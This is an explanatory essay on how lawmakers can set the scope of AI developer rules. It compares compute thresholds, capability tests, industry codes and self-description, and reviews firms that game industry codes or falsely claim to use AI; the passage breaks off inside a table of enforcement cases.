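# How regulators can define which firms count as AI developers

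## Four ways to decide which firms a rule covers

Several governments now place legal duties on the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Depending on the law, a company must document its models, test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft or report serious incidents. Every such law needs a scope rule that sets which firms, products or activities it covers. Lawyers distinguish what a law regulates from whom it regulates. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) examined what to regulate and left aside whom to regulate, a question he said "deserves a paper on its own".

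Legislators who ask firms whether they count as AI developers should expect biased answers. A firm covered by the rule pays for testing, paperwork and lawyers that a competitor outside it does not need, so some firms have a reason to say no. Others have a reason to say yes, because customers and investors like the name "AI company", and even a firm with little AI may want it.

Leaving the term vague does not help either. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, an unclear definition leads cautious firms to do more than the law requires, while others break it unintentionally and face penalties. ("Frontier model" is a legal label for the most capable or most expensively trained models, and each law defines it differently.) MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* says a small drafting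 choice in an American state bill can decide whether the bill covers a handful of laboratories, a wide range of software companies, or nearly any business that meaningfully alters an AI system.

### The supply chain

Deciding which firms a rule covers is difficult partly because several firms contribute to most AI products. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them from a chip owner, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services. The developer is the firm that trains the model, or changes one substantially; the term in EU law is "provider". Most of the laws in question concern general-purpose models, also known in American laws as foundation models, which can do many tasks and which other firms can build into many products. A downstream modifier takes a model that another firm made and trains it further, for instance on medical texts.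 The deployer uses an AI system that someone else made, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot it bought on its website.

Modifiers are numerous because further training costs far less than training from scratch. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) estimates that there are thousands. Its term, "downstream developer", also covers firms that alter a model without training it, for example by writing software that lets it act as an agent. A Microsoft service that lets clients adapt OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Legislators cannot easily ignore modifiers, because they can remove the original developer's safety training, sometimes by accident. But legislators also cannot easily treat a hobbyist and a multinational alike.

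Many firms also have more than one role. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, starting from 36 large model providers, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors. The 36 providers include Nvidia, which also designs chips, and IBM, which also rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. OpenAI does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. The map leaves out private deals, so the overlaps are probably greater than it shows. Because many firms are both developers and deployers, a law with separate duties for each has to assign those duties according to what a firm does with a particular model.

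Cen and colleagues also had no settled definition of a single organisation to work from, and any regulator would have the same problem. A regulator could treat Google DeepMind as a separate firm, as part of Google, or as part of Alphabet, and the choice changes how much revenue, staff and computing power would count under a scope rule.

Different parties along the chain also know different things. Users know best what they will rely on a system for, but they may never hear of the faults its developer found. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) therefore argues against placing the whole burden on any one party, because that party would be responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control.

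### The tests

Legislators have four main ways to decide which firms count as AI developers. A rule can rely on self-description, meaning what a firm says it is or does. It can go by the kind of product the firm sells. It can set a compute threshold, so that the law applies when training a model takes more than a given number of arithmetic operations. Or it can use a capability test, which measures how well a model performs on set tasks.

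| Test | What it measures | Who holds the evidence | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | The firm's statement about itself | The firm, which writes the statement | At any time, even before a model exists |
| Product type | What the product is for, or what kind of system it is | The firm during design; anyone who can inspect the product on sale | To the firm before training, to most outsiders after release |
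| Training compute | Arithmetic operations spent on training | The firm and the owner of the chips | As an estimate before training, as a final count after it |
| Capability | Scores on set tasks | The firm, and outsiders with access to the model | After training |

What a law can require of a firm depends on when the firm learns that the law covers it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, give the example of rules on training data, which a firm can hardly follow if it learns only after release that they apply. Compute thresholds give firms earlier notice because firms budget for compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training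 run whether a model will pass a threshold. A model's capabilities can be tested only once it exists, so a capability test can govern its release but not much of its training. EU regulators may also consider how many people use a model, which becomes clear even later.

Someone also has to check whether a firm is covered. Self-description is the hardest method to check, because the firm decides for itself and nobody else has to agree. Bommasani and colleagues point to earlier AI policy in New York, under which firms judged for themselves whether they were in scope. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which an outsider who sees no filing cannot tell whether the firm is breaking the rule or is not covered by it. Product type is easier to check, at least once the product is on sale, though the answer can depend a good deal on what the seller says the product is for.

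To check the compute a firm has declared, a regulator can ask for two estimates made by different methods and compare them. Finding a training run that nobody declared is harder and requires other sources. Erben and colleagues list duties on cloud companies to identify their large customers, a register of big computing clusters, closer scrutiny of models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, and protection for whistleblowers. They doubt that thorough checking is feasible without new legal powers or international agreements.

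Much of the appeal of a capability test is that anyone with access to the model can rerun it. Choosing the test is difficult because benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models, measure a general-purpose model's abilities poorly. Bommasani and colleagues also leave open which evaluations of risk are trustworthy enough to use in law.

A fifth approach, now under discussion, considers the size of the company rather than the model, measured by revenue, headcount or research spending. Such a test is easy to apply using company accounts. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues advised against the ordinary versions of it. A rule based on size could miss small firms like the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had already built an influential model, and cover huge companies from other industries that were only trying AI out.

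### Counting training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on a computer. A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

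Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's notes to its database of models, explains where the 6 comes from. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, adding another 4. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count.

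How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of a 2025 online textbook by engineers then at Google DeepMind, works the sum for a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token

(4.2 × 10¹¹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total

One of the Google chips in the example, running at top speed, would need 435 years for this. 8,960 of them running at 40% of top speed would take about 44 days. The total falls between the EU's two thresholds, 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and below the usual American threshold of 10²⁶. The formula also reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

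Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a detailed count for a larger, 405-billion-parameter Llama model and found a gap of about 6%, which is small compared with thresholds that differ by a factor of ten or more. A second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed they reached. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate when a firm publishes little. Epoch AI gives its best-documented estimates a margin of a factor of 3 either way, and its most speculative ones, including its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, a factor of about 31.

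There is less agreement on which compute to count than on how to calculate it. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Erben and colleagues would count at most the operations the stronger model performs to guide the training, and exclude those used to make it. The Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to train the stronger model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reports that the guidelines assume a firm that modifies a model has become a provider when its own training takes more than a third of the original model's compute.

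### Proxies and the two kinds of error

Compute is an easily measured proxy for what lawmakers care about. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Proxies also become outdated. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform each second. Ordinary computers soon reached that number, and the government revised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years.

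Any proxy misclassifies some firms. False inclusion means covering a firm the law was not meant for, and false exclusion means missing one it was meant for. Schuett calls definitions with these faults over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and shows that a single definition can be both. For example, a law that defines AI as a system that achieves goals in the world would cover game-playing programs, which need no regulation, but miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal.

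Legislators can reduce false exclusion by covering firms that meet either of two tests, or reduce false inclusion by covering only firms that meet both. Each choice increases the other error. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that passed a compute threshold or could be expected to perform as well as models that did. The final version required both a compute threshold and a minimum training cost.

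### Overclaiming and underclaiming

Firms may also misdescribe themselves. Some overclaim, which means saying they belong to a category when they do not, to gain from the label. Others underclaim, which means denying that they belong when they do, to avoid the category's duties. If the label helps firms sell products or raise money, regulators should expect overclaiming, and a rule that relies on self-description will tend to produce false inclusions. If the label brings audits and fines, they should expect underclaiming, and the same rule will tend to produce false exclusions.

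Overclaiming and underclaiming also need different remedies. An overclaimer makes its claim publicly, where customers, investors and competitors have reason to challenge it, and an authority can demand proof before a firm uses the name. An underclaimer stays silent and holds most of the evidence, so the authority has to investigate. A rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that stands unless the firm disproves it, can make that easier. The EU's upper compute threshold works this way.

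A firm can underclaim without making a false statement by changing what it builds. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of training compute creates an incentive for designs that comply with its wording but keep compute from being counted. A firm could also tell investors that a model is its own and tell the regulator that it is somebody else's.

### Four invented firms

Four invented firms show how much the results of the tests for coverage can differ. The cyber scores in the table come from tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while the owner of a closed model keeps them private.

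| Firm | Training compute | Revenue | AI research spending | Model | Cyber scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a laboratory | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $2bn | $3bn | Closed | Leading |
| B, a start-up | 5 × 10²³ FLOP, added to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ | $300m | $40m | Built on another firm's open-weight model | Middling |
| C, a retailer | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $100bn, 1% of it from AI | $2bn | Closed | Below the leaders |
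| D, a small laboratory | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with everything counted | $50m | $90m | Open-weight | Near-leading |

Firm A is what most people picture when they hear "AI developer", and it spends more on research than it earns. Firm B advertises "our own model", but its training added only a tenth to the compute another firm had already used. Firm C sells groceries and clothes, and few of its customers would call it an AI company, but it trained a model with 40% as much compute as A's. Firm D used distillation to come close to the leading cyber scores with about a sixtieth of A's compute, and it lets anyone download the resulting model.

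## Industry codes and firms that choose their own

Governments already classify firms with industry codes, numbers that each stand for a line of business such as papermaking or software publishing. A legislature could add a code for AI developers and attach duties to it. Existing codes show how well that might work, because firms supply much of the information behind them and some codes qualify firms for money or exemptions.

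### How a firm gets its code

American industry codes began as a tool for statisticians. According to Saylor Academy's course text *North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)*, a federal board set up a committee in 1937 to design a single classification for the government's data on industries. Its work led to the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), whose four-digit codes become more specific from left to right. Business services have the code 73, computer programming and data processing 737, and packaged software 7372. In 1997 the United States, Canada and Mexico adopted a six-digit replacement, NAICS. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American public companies, still uses SIC.

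Various U.S. agencies assign NAICS codes for their own purposes and by their own methods, and no central agency monitors or approves the results, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The bureau gives each establishment, usually a single site such as a shop or factory, one code based on the activity that earns the most revenue there. It generally relies on what the business wrote on a survey, census or administrative form. The bureau's *Employer Categories and Corresponding Establishment NAICS Industries* describes a different method for whole enterprises, based on payroll. A company that earns most of its revenue in one line of business and employs most of its staff in another could therefore get a different main industry from each method.

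A public company has more say over its SIC code. It chooses one when it first registers with the SEC, based mainly on its largest source of revenue. According to the SEC's *Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) Code List*, the code helps determine which office reviews the company's filings. A metal miner, for example, deals with the Office of Energy & Transportation. If its business changes, the company can ask the SEC for a new code. *SIC Codes* (2023), a note on a website for securities lawyers, describes making this request by e-mail. SEC staff sometimes object to the code a company wants.

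Under the EU's system, NACE, national statistical offices assign the codes, usually starting from what a firm declares when it registers. They look for the activity with the most value added, which is roughly sales minus what the firm paid other firms for goods and services. The French statistical office, for example, assigns each firm its code. British companies pick their own when they file with the company register, using codes that closely follow an earlier edition of NACE.

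Investors mostly use the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), which the index companies MSCI and S&P created in 1999. Analysts at MSCI and S&P assign each company's code based mainly on revenue, but they also consider earnings and how the market sees the company. Of the four systems, GICS gives firms the least control over their codes, since they can only try to persuade the analysts.

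| System | Measure of the main activity | Who assigns the code | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC, as the SEC uses it | Sales | The company, which needs the SEC's agreement to change it | SEC staff |
| NAICS | Revenue at each site; payroll for whole enterprises | Each agency, largely from the firm's own answers | No central authority |
| NACE | Value added | Usually a national statistical office, from the firm's declaration | The same office, partly through surveys |
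| GICS | Mainly revenue | MSCI and S&P | The same two companies |

### The largest-activity rule

All four systems classify a firm with several activities by its main one. Suppose a company gets 51% of its sales from software and 49% from paper, so it counts as a software company. If software falls to 49% the next year and paper rises to 51%, it counts as a paper company, though its staff, buildings and products may be the same. This shift of two percentage points changes the code, but a fall in software from 99% of sales to 51% would not.

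When a firm has three or more activities, its classification also depends on how the system groups them. Suppose a firm gets 40% of its value added from paper, 35% from programming and 25% from hosting data. Classified by its largest single activity, it is a papermaker. NACE works from the top down, choosing the largest broad section first and then the largest activity within it. Programming and hosting belong to the same section, which has 60% of the value added, so NACE classifies the firm as a programming company.

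### One firm, two codes

Financial researchers often take industry codes from one of two databases, Compustat or CRSP. *The Impact of Industry Classifications on Financial Research* (Kahle and Walkling, 1996) compared the SIC codes of about 10,000 firms that appeared in both between 1974 and 1993. More than 36% of the codes differed in the first two digits, which identify the broad industry, and nearly 80% differed somewhere in the four digits.

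The choice of database can change a study's result. An earlier paper, *Differences between COMPUSTAT and CRSP SIC codes and related effects on research*, repeated part of a published study with both sets of codes. The original finding was statistically significant with Compustat's codes but not with CRSP's. Kahle and Walkling later simulated a typical financial experiment, in which researchers match each firm to another in the same industry and compare their performance. Compustat's codes were better for detecting unusual performance, and four-digit matches worked better than two-digit ones. The detailed codes therefore contained useful information, even though the databases often disagreed about them.

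A law covering "firms in industry 7372" would have to specify whose list applies, because many firms would be in that industry on one list but not on another. These disagreements do not mean that firms misreported anything.

### Just over the 50% line

A firm with 49% of its sales in a fashionable industry needs only slightly more sales there to get that industry's code. Chen, Cohen and Lou (2016), in *Industry Window Dressing*, looked for signs that American companies take advantage of this. Their data had 45,904 yearly records of companies that operated in several industries, from 1980 to 2010. Each year they ranked about 70 industries by how much money was flowing into mutual funds that held shares in them, and called the top 20 "favorable". They picked out companies with one of their two largest lines of business in a favorable industry and the other outside it.

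The number of these companies jumped by 29% at the point where the favorable line made up 50% of sales, with no similar jump at any other percentage. If managers did not care about the code, about as many companies would be expected to fall just below 50% as just above it. The jump disappeared when Chen and colleagues sorted the same companies by profits or assets, which do not affect the code.

Some companies apparently cut prices to push a favorable industry's share of their sales above 50%. Companies with 50–55% of their sales in the favorable industry had profit margins there almost 18% lower than companies with slightly smaller or larger shares. Inventories grew about 30% more slowly at companies in the 50–60% range, which is consistent with selling off stock. Spending on research and equipment showed no such change, which makes it less likely that these companies were really moving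 into the new industry. Others may have adjusted their accounts. Companies that switched into a favorable industry were 39% more likely than non-switchers to correct their published accounts later. The normal rate of such corrections is 4.5%.

Companies had good reasons to want the code. Among funds that specialised in an industry, 23% held a typical company just below the cutoff for the code and 33% held one just above it. The share of a company's analysts who specialised in the industry rose from 33% to 52%. When a company announced results that moved it into a favourable industry, its shares returned 1.4 percentage points more than those of other companies over three days. Companies that switched also sold new shares more often.

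Chen and colleagues give the example of Rock of Ages, a company that quarried stone and made gravestones. Its main industry code was in retail. In 2008, when commodity prices were high and investors were putting a lot of money into mining funds, it got 50.7% of its sales from mining and its main code changed to mining.

The study is good evidence that some companies manage their codes, but it doesn't show which ones. Rock of Ages, for example, might have reached 50.7% without trying. The results on investors are less secure, because companies that choose their side of the cutoff may differ in other ways from those on the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They repeated the tests on companies whose two main lines of business were both favorable or both unfavorable, which had no obvious reason to manage their codes, and found much the same investor behavior.

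The price cuts are harder for a regulator to deal with than the accounting corrections. A company that reached 51% by selling goods cheaply does make most of its sales in that industry, so an audit would find no false statement, even though the company has in effect overclaimed.

### Codes that bring money

Industry codes have also affected which firms could get public money. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Small Business Administration (SBA) ran the Paycheck Protection Program, which guaranteed loans to small businesses and forgave the loans if the borrower spent the money on wages and other permitted costs. Borrowers generally could have no more than 500 employees unless they met the SBA's size limit for their industry. Congress made an exception for NAICS codes beginning with 72, which cover hotels and restaurants. These businesses could have up to 500 employees at each location,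 and many did not have to count the staff of affiliated companies. A restaurant chain with 40 sites and 50 people at each could therefore borrow, even though it employed 2,000 people.

When the program offered second loans in 2021, code 72 also increased the amount a firm could borrow. The SBA's *Second Draw Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) Loans* (2021) set the maximum at 2.5 times average monthly payroll for most borrowers and 3.5 times for those with code 72. A café with a monthly payroll of $20,000 could borrow $70,000, while a hairdresser with the same payroll could borrow $50,000.

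At first the SBA barely checked codes, because its application form did not ask for one. The SBA Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of SBA's Implementation of the Paycheck Protection Program* (2021) found 222,096 loans, worth about $9.9 billion, to businesses with no industry on record. SBA officials said they had left the question out to keep the form simple. The inspectors recommended adding it, and the SBA agreed.

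For second loans, the SBA let self-employed borrowers use the higher multiple only if the code on their latest tax return also began with 72. Self-Help (2021), a lender, told its borrowers that this was their NAICS code and that restaurants and caterers that had left the line blank by mistake had an alternative. The check was sensible because most people had filled in the code before it could get them a larger loan. But borrowers had still chosen the code themselves, and someone who filed a 2020 return early in 2021 could have chosen it with the loan in mind.

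It is unclear how many borrowers falsely claimed code 72. For *Eligibility of PPP Loans Exceeding Maximum Size Standards* (2025), the SBA Office of Inspector General looked for businesses that were too large for the program, but it left out code 72 because that code's limit applied to each location. The office first found 355 loans to businesses that seemed too large. After correcting data errors, it still had doubts about 79 and examined 64 of them. The SBA had forgiven 48 of the 64, worth about $343 million, without properly establishing that the borrower was small enough. In 29 cases, nobody had done the required manual review. In most of the others, the reviewers lacked payroll or tax records they needed.

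Those figures concern headcount, so they do not show that borrowers lied about their industry. But the SBA failed to check most of these loans properly even after its system flagged them as possibly ineligible, so it seems unlikely to have checked industry codes more carefully.

Small-business contracting has better safeguards. US agencies reserve some contracts for small firms, and the official who writes the tender assigns the contract a NAICS code. The SBA's size limit for that code then determines which bidders count as small. In 2023, the limit was $34 million in average annual revenue for custom programming and 1,000 employees for most research in engineering and the physical sciences. A software firm with 400 employees and average annual revenue of $100 million would therefore have counted as small for a research contract but not for a programming contract.

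Bidders have good reason to dispute a code in that situation. A firm that the code puts at a disadvantage can appeal to the SBA's Office of Hearings and Appeals, normally within ten days of the tender, and a losing bidder can challenge the winner's claim to be small. These safeguards don't rely on the bidder's honesty, because the buyer picks the code and competitors who stand to lose the contract watch for mistakes. A pandemic borrower had no competitor with a similar reason to check its claims.

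Other industry codes exempt firms from certain duties. The US workplace-safety regulator excuses employers in some low-risk industries from keeping routine injury records, and the country's public register of toxic releases covers only some industries. A firm could save work by choosing an exempt code. Well-documented cases of this are hard to find, but exempt firms file no reports, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it does not happen.

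### Where AI developers fit

Current industry codes do not identify AI developers. NAICS, the North American system, had no separate industry for them in its 2022 edition, and the next edition is due in 2027. NACE, the EU system, also had none in the revision that statistical offices began using in 2025. The SEC's codes come from a system last revised in 1987. An AI laboratory could reasonably describe itself as a software publisher, a programming firm, a provider of computing infrastructure or a research organisation.

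The internet industry had the same problem. *Text-Based Network Industries and Endogenous Product Differentiation* (Hoberg and Phillips, 2016) notes that hundreds of new technology and web companies were classified under "business services" in the late 1990s. In 1997 the SIC group for computer programming and data processing contained more than 600 public companies, from video game publishers to suppliers of hospital software.

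Statisticians could add a code for AI developers, but a rule that classifies each firm by its largest activity would still leave out some important developers. Firm C, the hypothetical retailer, trained a large model but gets only 1% of its revenue from AI. Its AI sales would have to grow from $1 billion to more than $99 billion to exceed its retail sales. Classifying it by payroll or value added would probably produce the same result, since its shops employ many people and account for nearly all of its business. If it used the model only to manage its own warehouses, it would have no AI sales.

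Firm A, the laboratory, would get the AI code. Firm B probably would too, although it mostly adapted someone else's model. Firm C would not, even though it used about 400 times as much training compute as Firm B added.

In SEC filings, Amazon has the SIC code for catalog and mail-order retailers and Nvidia has the code for semiconductors, yet both also train large AI models. Under a rule based on SIC codes, the SEC would have to either classify both companies primarily as AI developers or leave them out.

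Looking at the codes of a company's separate sites would help. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, each establishment of an enterprise gets a NAICS code for its own main activity, so C's laboratory could have a research code even though its shops have retail codes. A law could cover any company with such a site, or any company that carries out a listed activity, much as the EU uses NACE codes to list green activities. But such a law would also cover thousands of firms with small AI teams. Legislators would need a second test to separate C from those firms, such as how much compute it used or what its model can do.

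### Repairing the codes

Industry codes were designed for statisticians, who need to count each site once so that the figures for all industries add up to the figure for the whole economy. Giving each site a single code does this well. If a few firms choose the wrong code, some of the errors cancel out in the totals, and a firm gains nothing by lying on a census form. But when a code determines who gets a loan or needs a safety audit, a firm may have a reason to lie, and a single error can matter.

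Better data can correct some of the faults. Hoberg and Phillips ignored the official codes and grouped companies by how they described their products. American public companies must describe their main products accurately in an annual report called a 10-K. Hoberg and Phillips collected these reports and used 50,673 of them, mostly from 1997 to 2008, in their main sample. From each description they kept the nouns and proper names, apart from place names and words that appeared in more than a quarter of all descriptions. They then scored every pair of companies by the words they shared:

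similarity = shared words ÷ √(words used by the first company × words used by the second)

Each word counts once, however often a company repeats it. Two companies that each use 200 different words and share 50 of them have a similarity of 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. Hoberg and Phillips placed two companies in the same industry if their similarity was above 21.32%, after a small adjustment for the length of the descriptions. They chose that threshold so that the method would link as many pairs of companies as three-digit SIC codes do.

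Under this method, each company has its own set of competitors. Suppose companies X and Y score 25%, X and Z score 27%, and Y and Z score 17%. X competes with both Y and Z, but Y and Z do not compete with each other. A single code for each company cannot represent this, because any two companies that share a code with X also share it with each other. The groups also change every year as companies rewrite their descriptions.

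The text-based groups separated different kinds of business better than the official codes did. Hoberg and Phillips measured how much average profitability varied across industries, since a useful classification should put companies with different economics in different groups. The figure was 0.204 for SIC codes, 0.205 for NAICS codes and 0.267 for the best version of their own method. The descriptions also revealed similarities that the codes missed. For example, Disney and Pixar had codes in unrelated industries before they merged in 2006, but their product descriptions put them in the same one. *Welcome to the Hoberg-Phillips Data Library* offers yearly groups for 1989 to 2023, and in 2025 Hoberg and Phillips added a version that uses a language-processing technique instead of simple word matching.

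A regulator could use the method to find companies whose products resemble those of known AI developers, but basing legal duties on the result would be risky. Hoberg and Phillips call their measures "less useful for policy and antitrust purposes", because companies could change their wording if they knew how it would be used. The duty to be accurate limits this only partly, since a company can choose among many accurate descriptions. One that wants investors to see it as an AI company can mention AI more often, and one that wants to avoid a safety law can write about "business software". The method also misses private companies, which do not file 10-Ks. Hoberg and Phillips suggest that it could work on company websites, but firms have even more freedom in what they write there.

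Audited accounts are harder for a company to change than its industry code. Since 1976 American accounting rules have required public companies to report separate figures for each line of business that makes up more than 10% of sales. A regulator could use these figures to work out a company's main industry instead of accepting the code it chose. Chen and colleagues found that the official code matched the largest line of business 95% of the time, so a regulator would mainly be correcting the other 5%. The regulator would still accept the code of a company that had cut prices to bring one line up to 51% of sales. Firm C could also avoid reporting AI separately, because AI makes up only 1% of its sales.

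## Companies that call themselves AI companies

A company can change its name without changing its business. In several stock-market booms, companies have named themselves after whatever technology was popular with investors. Acadian's *Name changes as a bubble symptom* describes how, in the 1960s, American Music Guild, which sold records and record players door to door, renamed itself Space-Tone before selling shares to the public. The share price rose from 2 to 14 within a few weeks. Share prices after a renaming are useful evidence about self-description because they show how much a label is worth to the firm that adopts it.

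### Dot-com, blockchain and AI names

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the 10 days around the announcement, the companies' shares returned about 74 percentage points more than movements in the wider market would predict. Companies that had little to do with the internet gained about as much as real internet businesses.

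Some of these companies may have announced other good news around the same time, but that would not easily explain why the gain depended so little on how much internet business a company did. Cooper and colleagues also found no later fall in the shares and called the gain permanent, but Brown (2026) points out in a newspaper column that the companies kept their gains only until technology shares crashed.

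Blockchain, the technology behind bitcoin, had the same effect in 2017. Long Island Iced Tea, a drinks company at risk of losing its place on the Nasdaq stock exchange, renamed itself Long Blockchain. According to Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching*, it had not yet found a blockchain company to work with, and its shares rose more than 400% in a day. Footwear Magazine's *Allbirds Stock Jumped 582% in One Day* (2026) puts the rise at 200%. The SEC opened an investigation, and Nasdaq later removed the company. Other firms have since swapped the blockchain label for AI. Invezz's *US firms pivot to AI as markets reward hype but punish missteps* (2026) reports that Applied Blockchain, for example, is now Applied Digital and sells computing power for AI.

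In April 2026, the wool sneaker company Allbirds announced that it would become NewBird AI and supply computing infrastructure. Wahba (2026) wrote in *From wool sneakers to GPUs* that it had "no history whatsoever" in that business. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's market value was about $21 million the day before the announcement. Its shares then closed up 582%, which implies a new value of about $140 million. Investors betting against the company had borrowed and sold almost a fifth of its stock, and some of the rise may have come from them having to buy shares back.

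NewBird AI's name was not necessarily false, because the company had announced a plan and did not claim to have carried it out. But a law covering every firm that calls itself an AI company would have covered it in April, when it had no AI business. Two months later it changed its name again, to Smartbird, and hired a chief executive who had run an AI computing company, according to Miami Herald's *Allbirds stock takes flight after announcing new CEO and name change*. Even if the plan succeeds, the company will own chips that other firms use, which does not make it a developer.

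### Counting the firms behind the label

The AI label is also unreliable for investors in private start-ups. In 2019 the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures checked 2,830 start-ups in 13 European countries that were considered AI companies, for *The State of AI 2019* (Kelnar, 2019). Its researchers read each company's website and product documents, looking for AI that was "material" to what the company offered (TechHQ, *40% of AI startups could be cashing in on hype*). About 40% showed little evidence of AI, which left some 1,600 companies (Barclays, 2019).

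The Quint, citing a report in Forbes, notes that outside websites that track start-ups had often applied the AI label, so the 40% figure does not mean that two in five founders lied. Kelnar thought most of the companies knew how these sites classified them, so some were probably content not to correct a mistake that flattered them. The review does not show how many would have claimed to be AI companies if a regulator had asked.

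MMC could also have missed companies that use AI without mentioning it, and included companies that falsely claim on their websites to have it. The 1,600 companies that passed were not all developers in the legal sense, because a start-up can depend heavily on AI bought from someone else.

Large public companies write about AI much more than before, but most of what they write about it doesn't describe AI they already use. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, collected 33,064 SEC filings from companies that had been in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, at some point between 2017 and 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. A language model sorted them, and Karasan used 1,000 passages that a human annotator had checked to correct its errors. A passage counted as "operational" only if it described a particular AI technology that the company was already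 using for a particular purpose.

Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of AI passages per 100 filings grew 6.3-fold, while the share that were operational fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Reports of actual use therefore grew about half as fast as talk of AI in general:

6.3 × (13.45 ÷ 25.76) ≈ 3.3

Most of the other growth was in general or unclear statements, with less in plans and trials. Not all of it was hype, since warnings to shareholders about the risks of AI also count as AI passages. Karasan did not check whether the companies' statements were true. Even the operational passages are too broad to identify developers in a law. One of Karasan's examples is a company that uses machine learning to route customer requests, and it could easily have bought that system.

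Other researchers compare companies' words with their spending. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) examined about 2,300 listed Chinese companies quarter by quarter. In 12.4% of the quarterly observations, the company talked a lot about AI but invested little in it. The paper cites a similar American figure of about 10.8%, and *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) cites Chinese studies that found 12–15%. These percentages depend on what the researchers counted as "a lot" of talk and "little" investment, so they don't measure how many companies are dishonest.

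*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing* also argues that the problem is getting worse, because generative AI has made it easy to write a sophisticated description of a company's technology. Writing one used to require some expertise, which gave investors a rough way to tell real AI companies from the rest.

### What the law punishes

Making false or exaggerated claims about AI is called AI washing, after "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. American authorities have brought several cases over it.

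In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia, based in Toronto, had claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it fed its clients' data into an AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia had no such AI. According to The Logic, the firm never got past planning to train on client data. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found both claims false or misleading.

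Presto Automation sold restaurants a system called Presto Voice that took drive-through orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes two kinds of misleading claim, one of which was about whose technology Presto was using. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech recognition that another company, Hi Auto, owned and operated, but Presto's filings called it "our technology". One press release mentioned developing the product in partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC decided that this did not tell investors how much Presto relied on Hi Auto.

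Presto then began installing units that used its own speech recognition, and claimed that the units eliminated human order taking. The software only turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in countries including the Philippines and India entered every order. A later version still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders. Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders went through without intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. In January 2023 one executive objected that the company was advertising its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

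The most serious accusations concern Nate, a start-up whose shopping app promised to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million and told investors that AI made the purchases without human intervention, except in a few unusual cases. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent", and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the automation figures and told staff to keep them secret. These are allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

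| Case | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Investment Advisers Act, including a rule against untrue advertisements | Censure, order to stop, $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | The same act and advertising rule | Censure, order to stop, $175,000 penalty |
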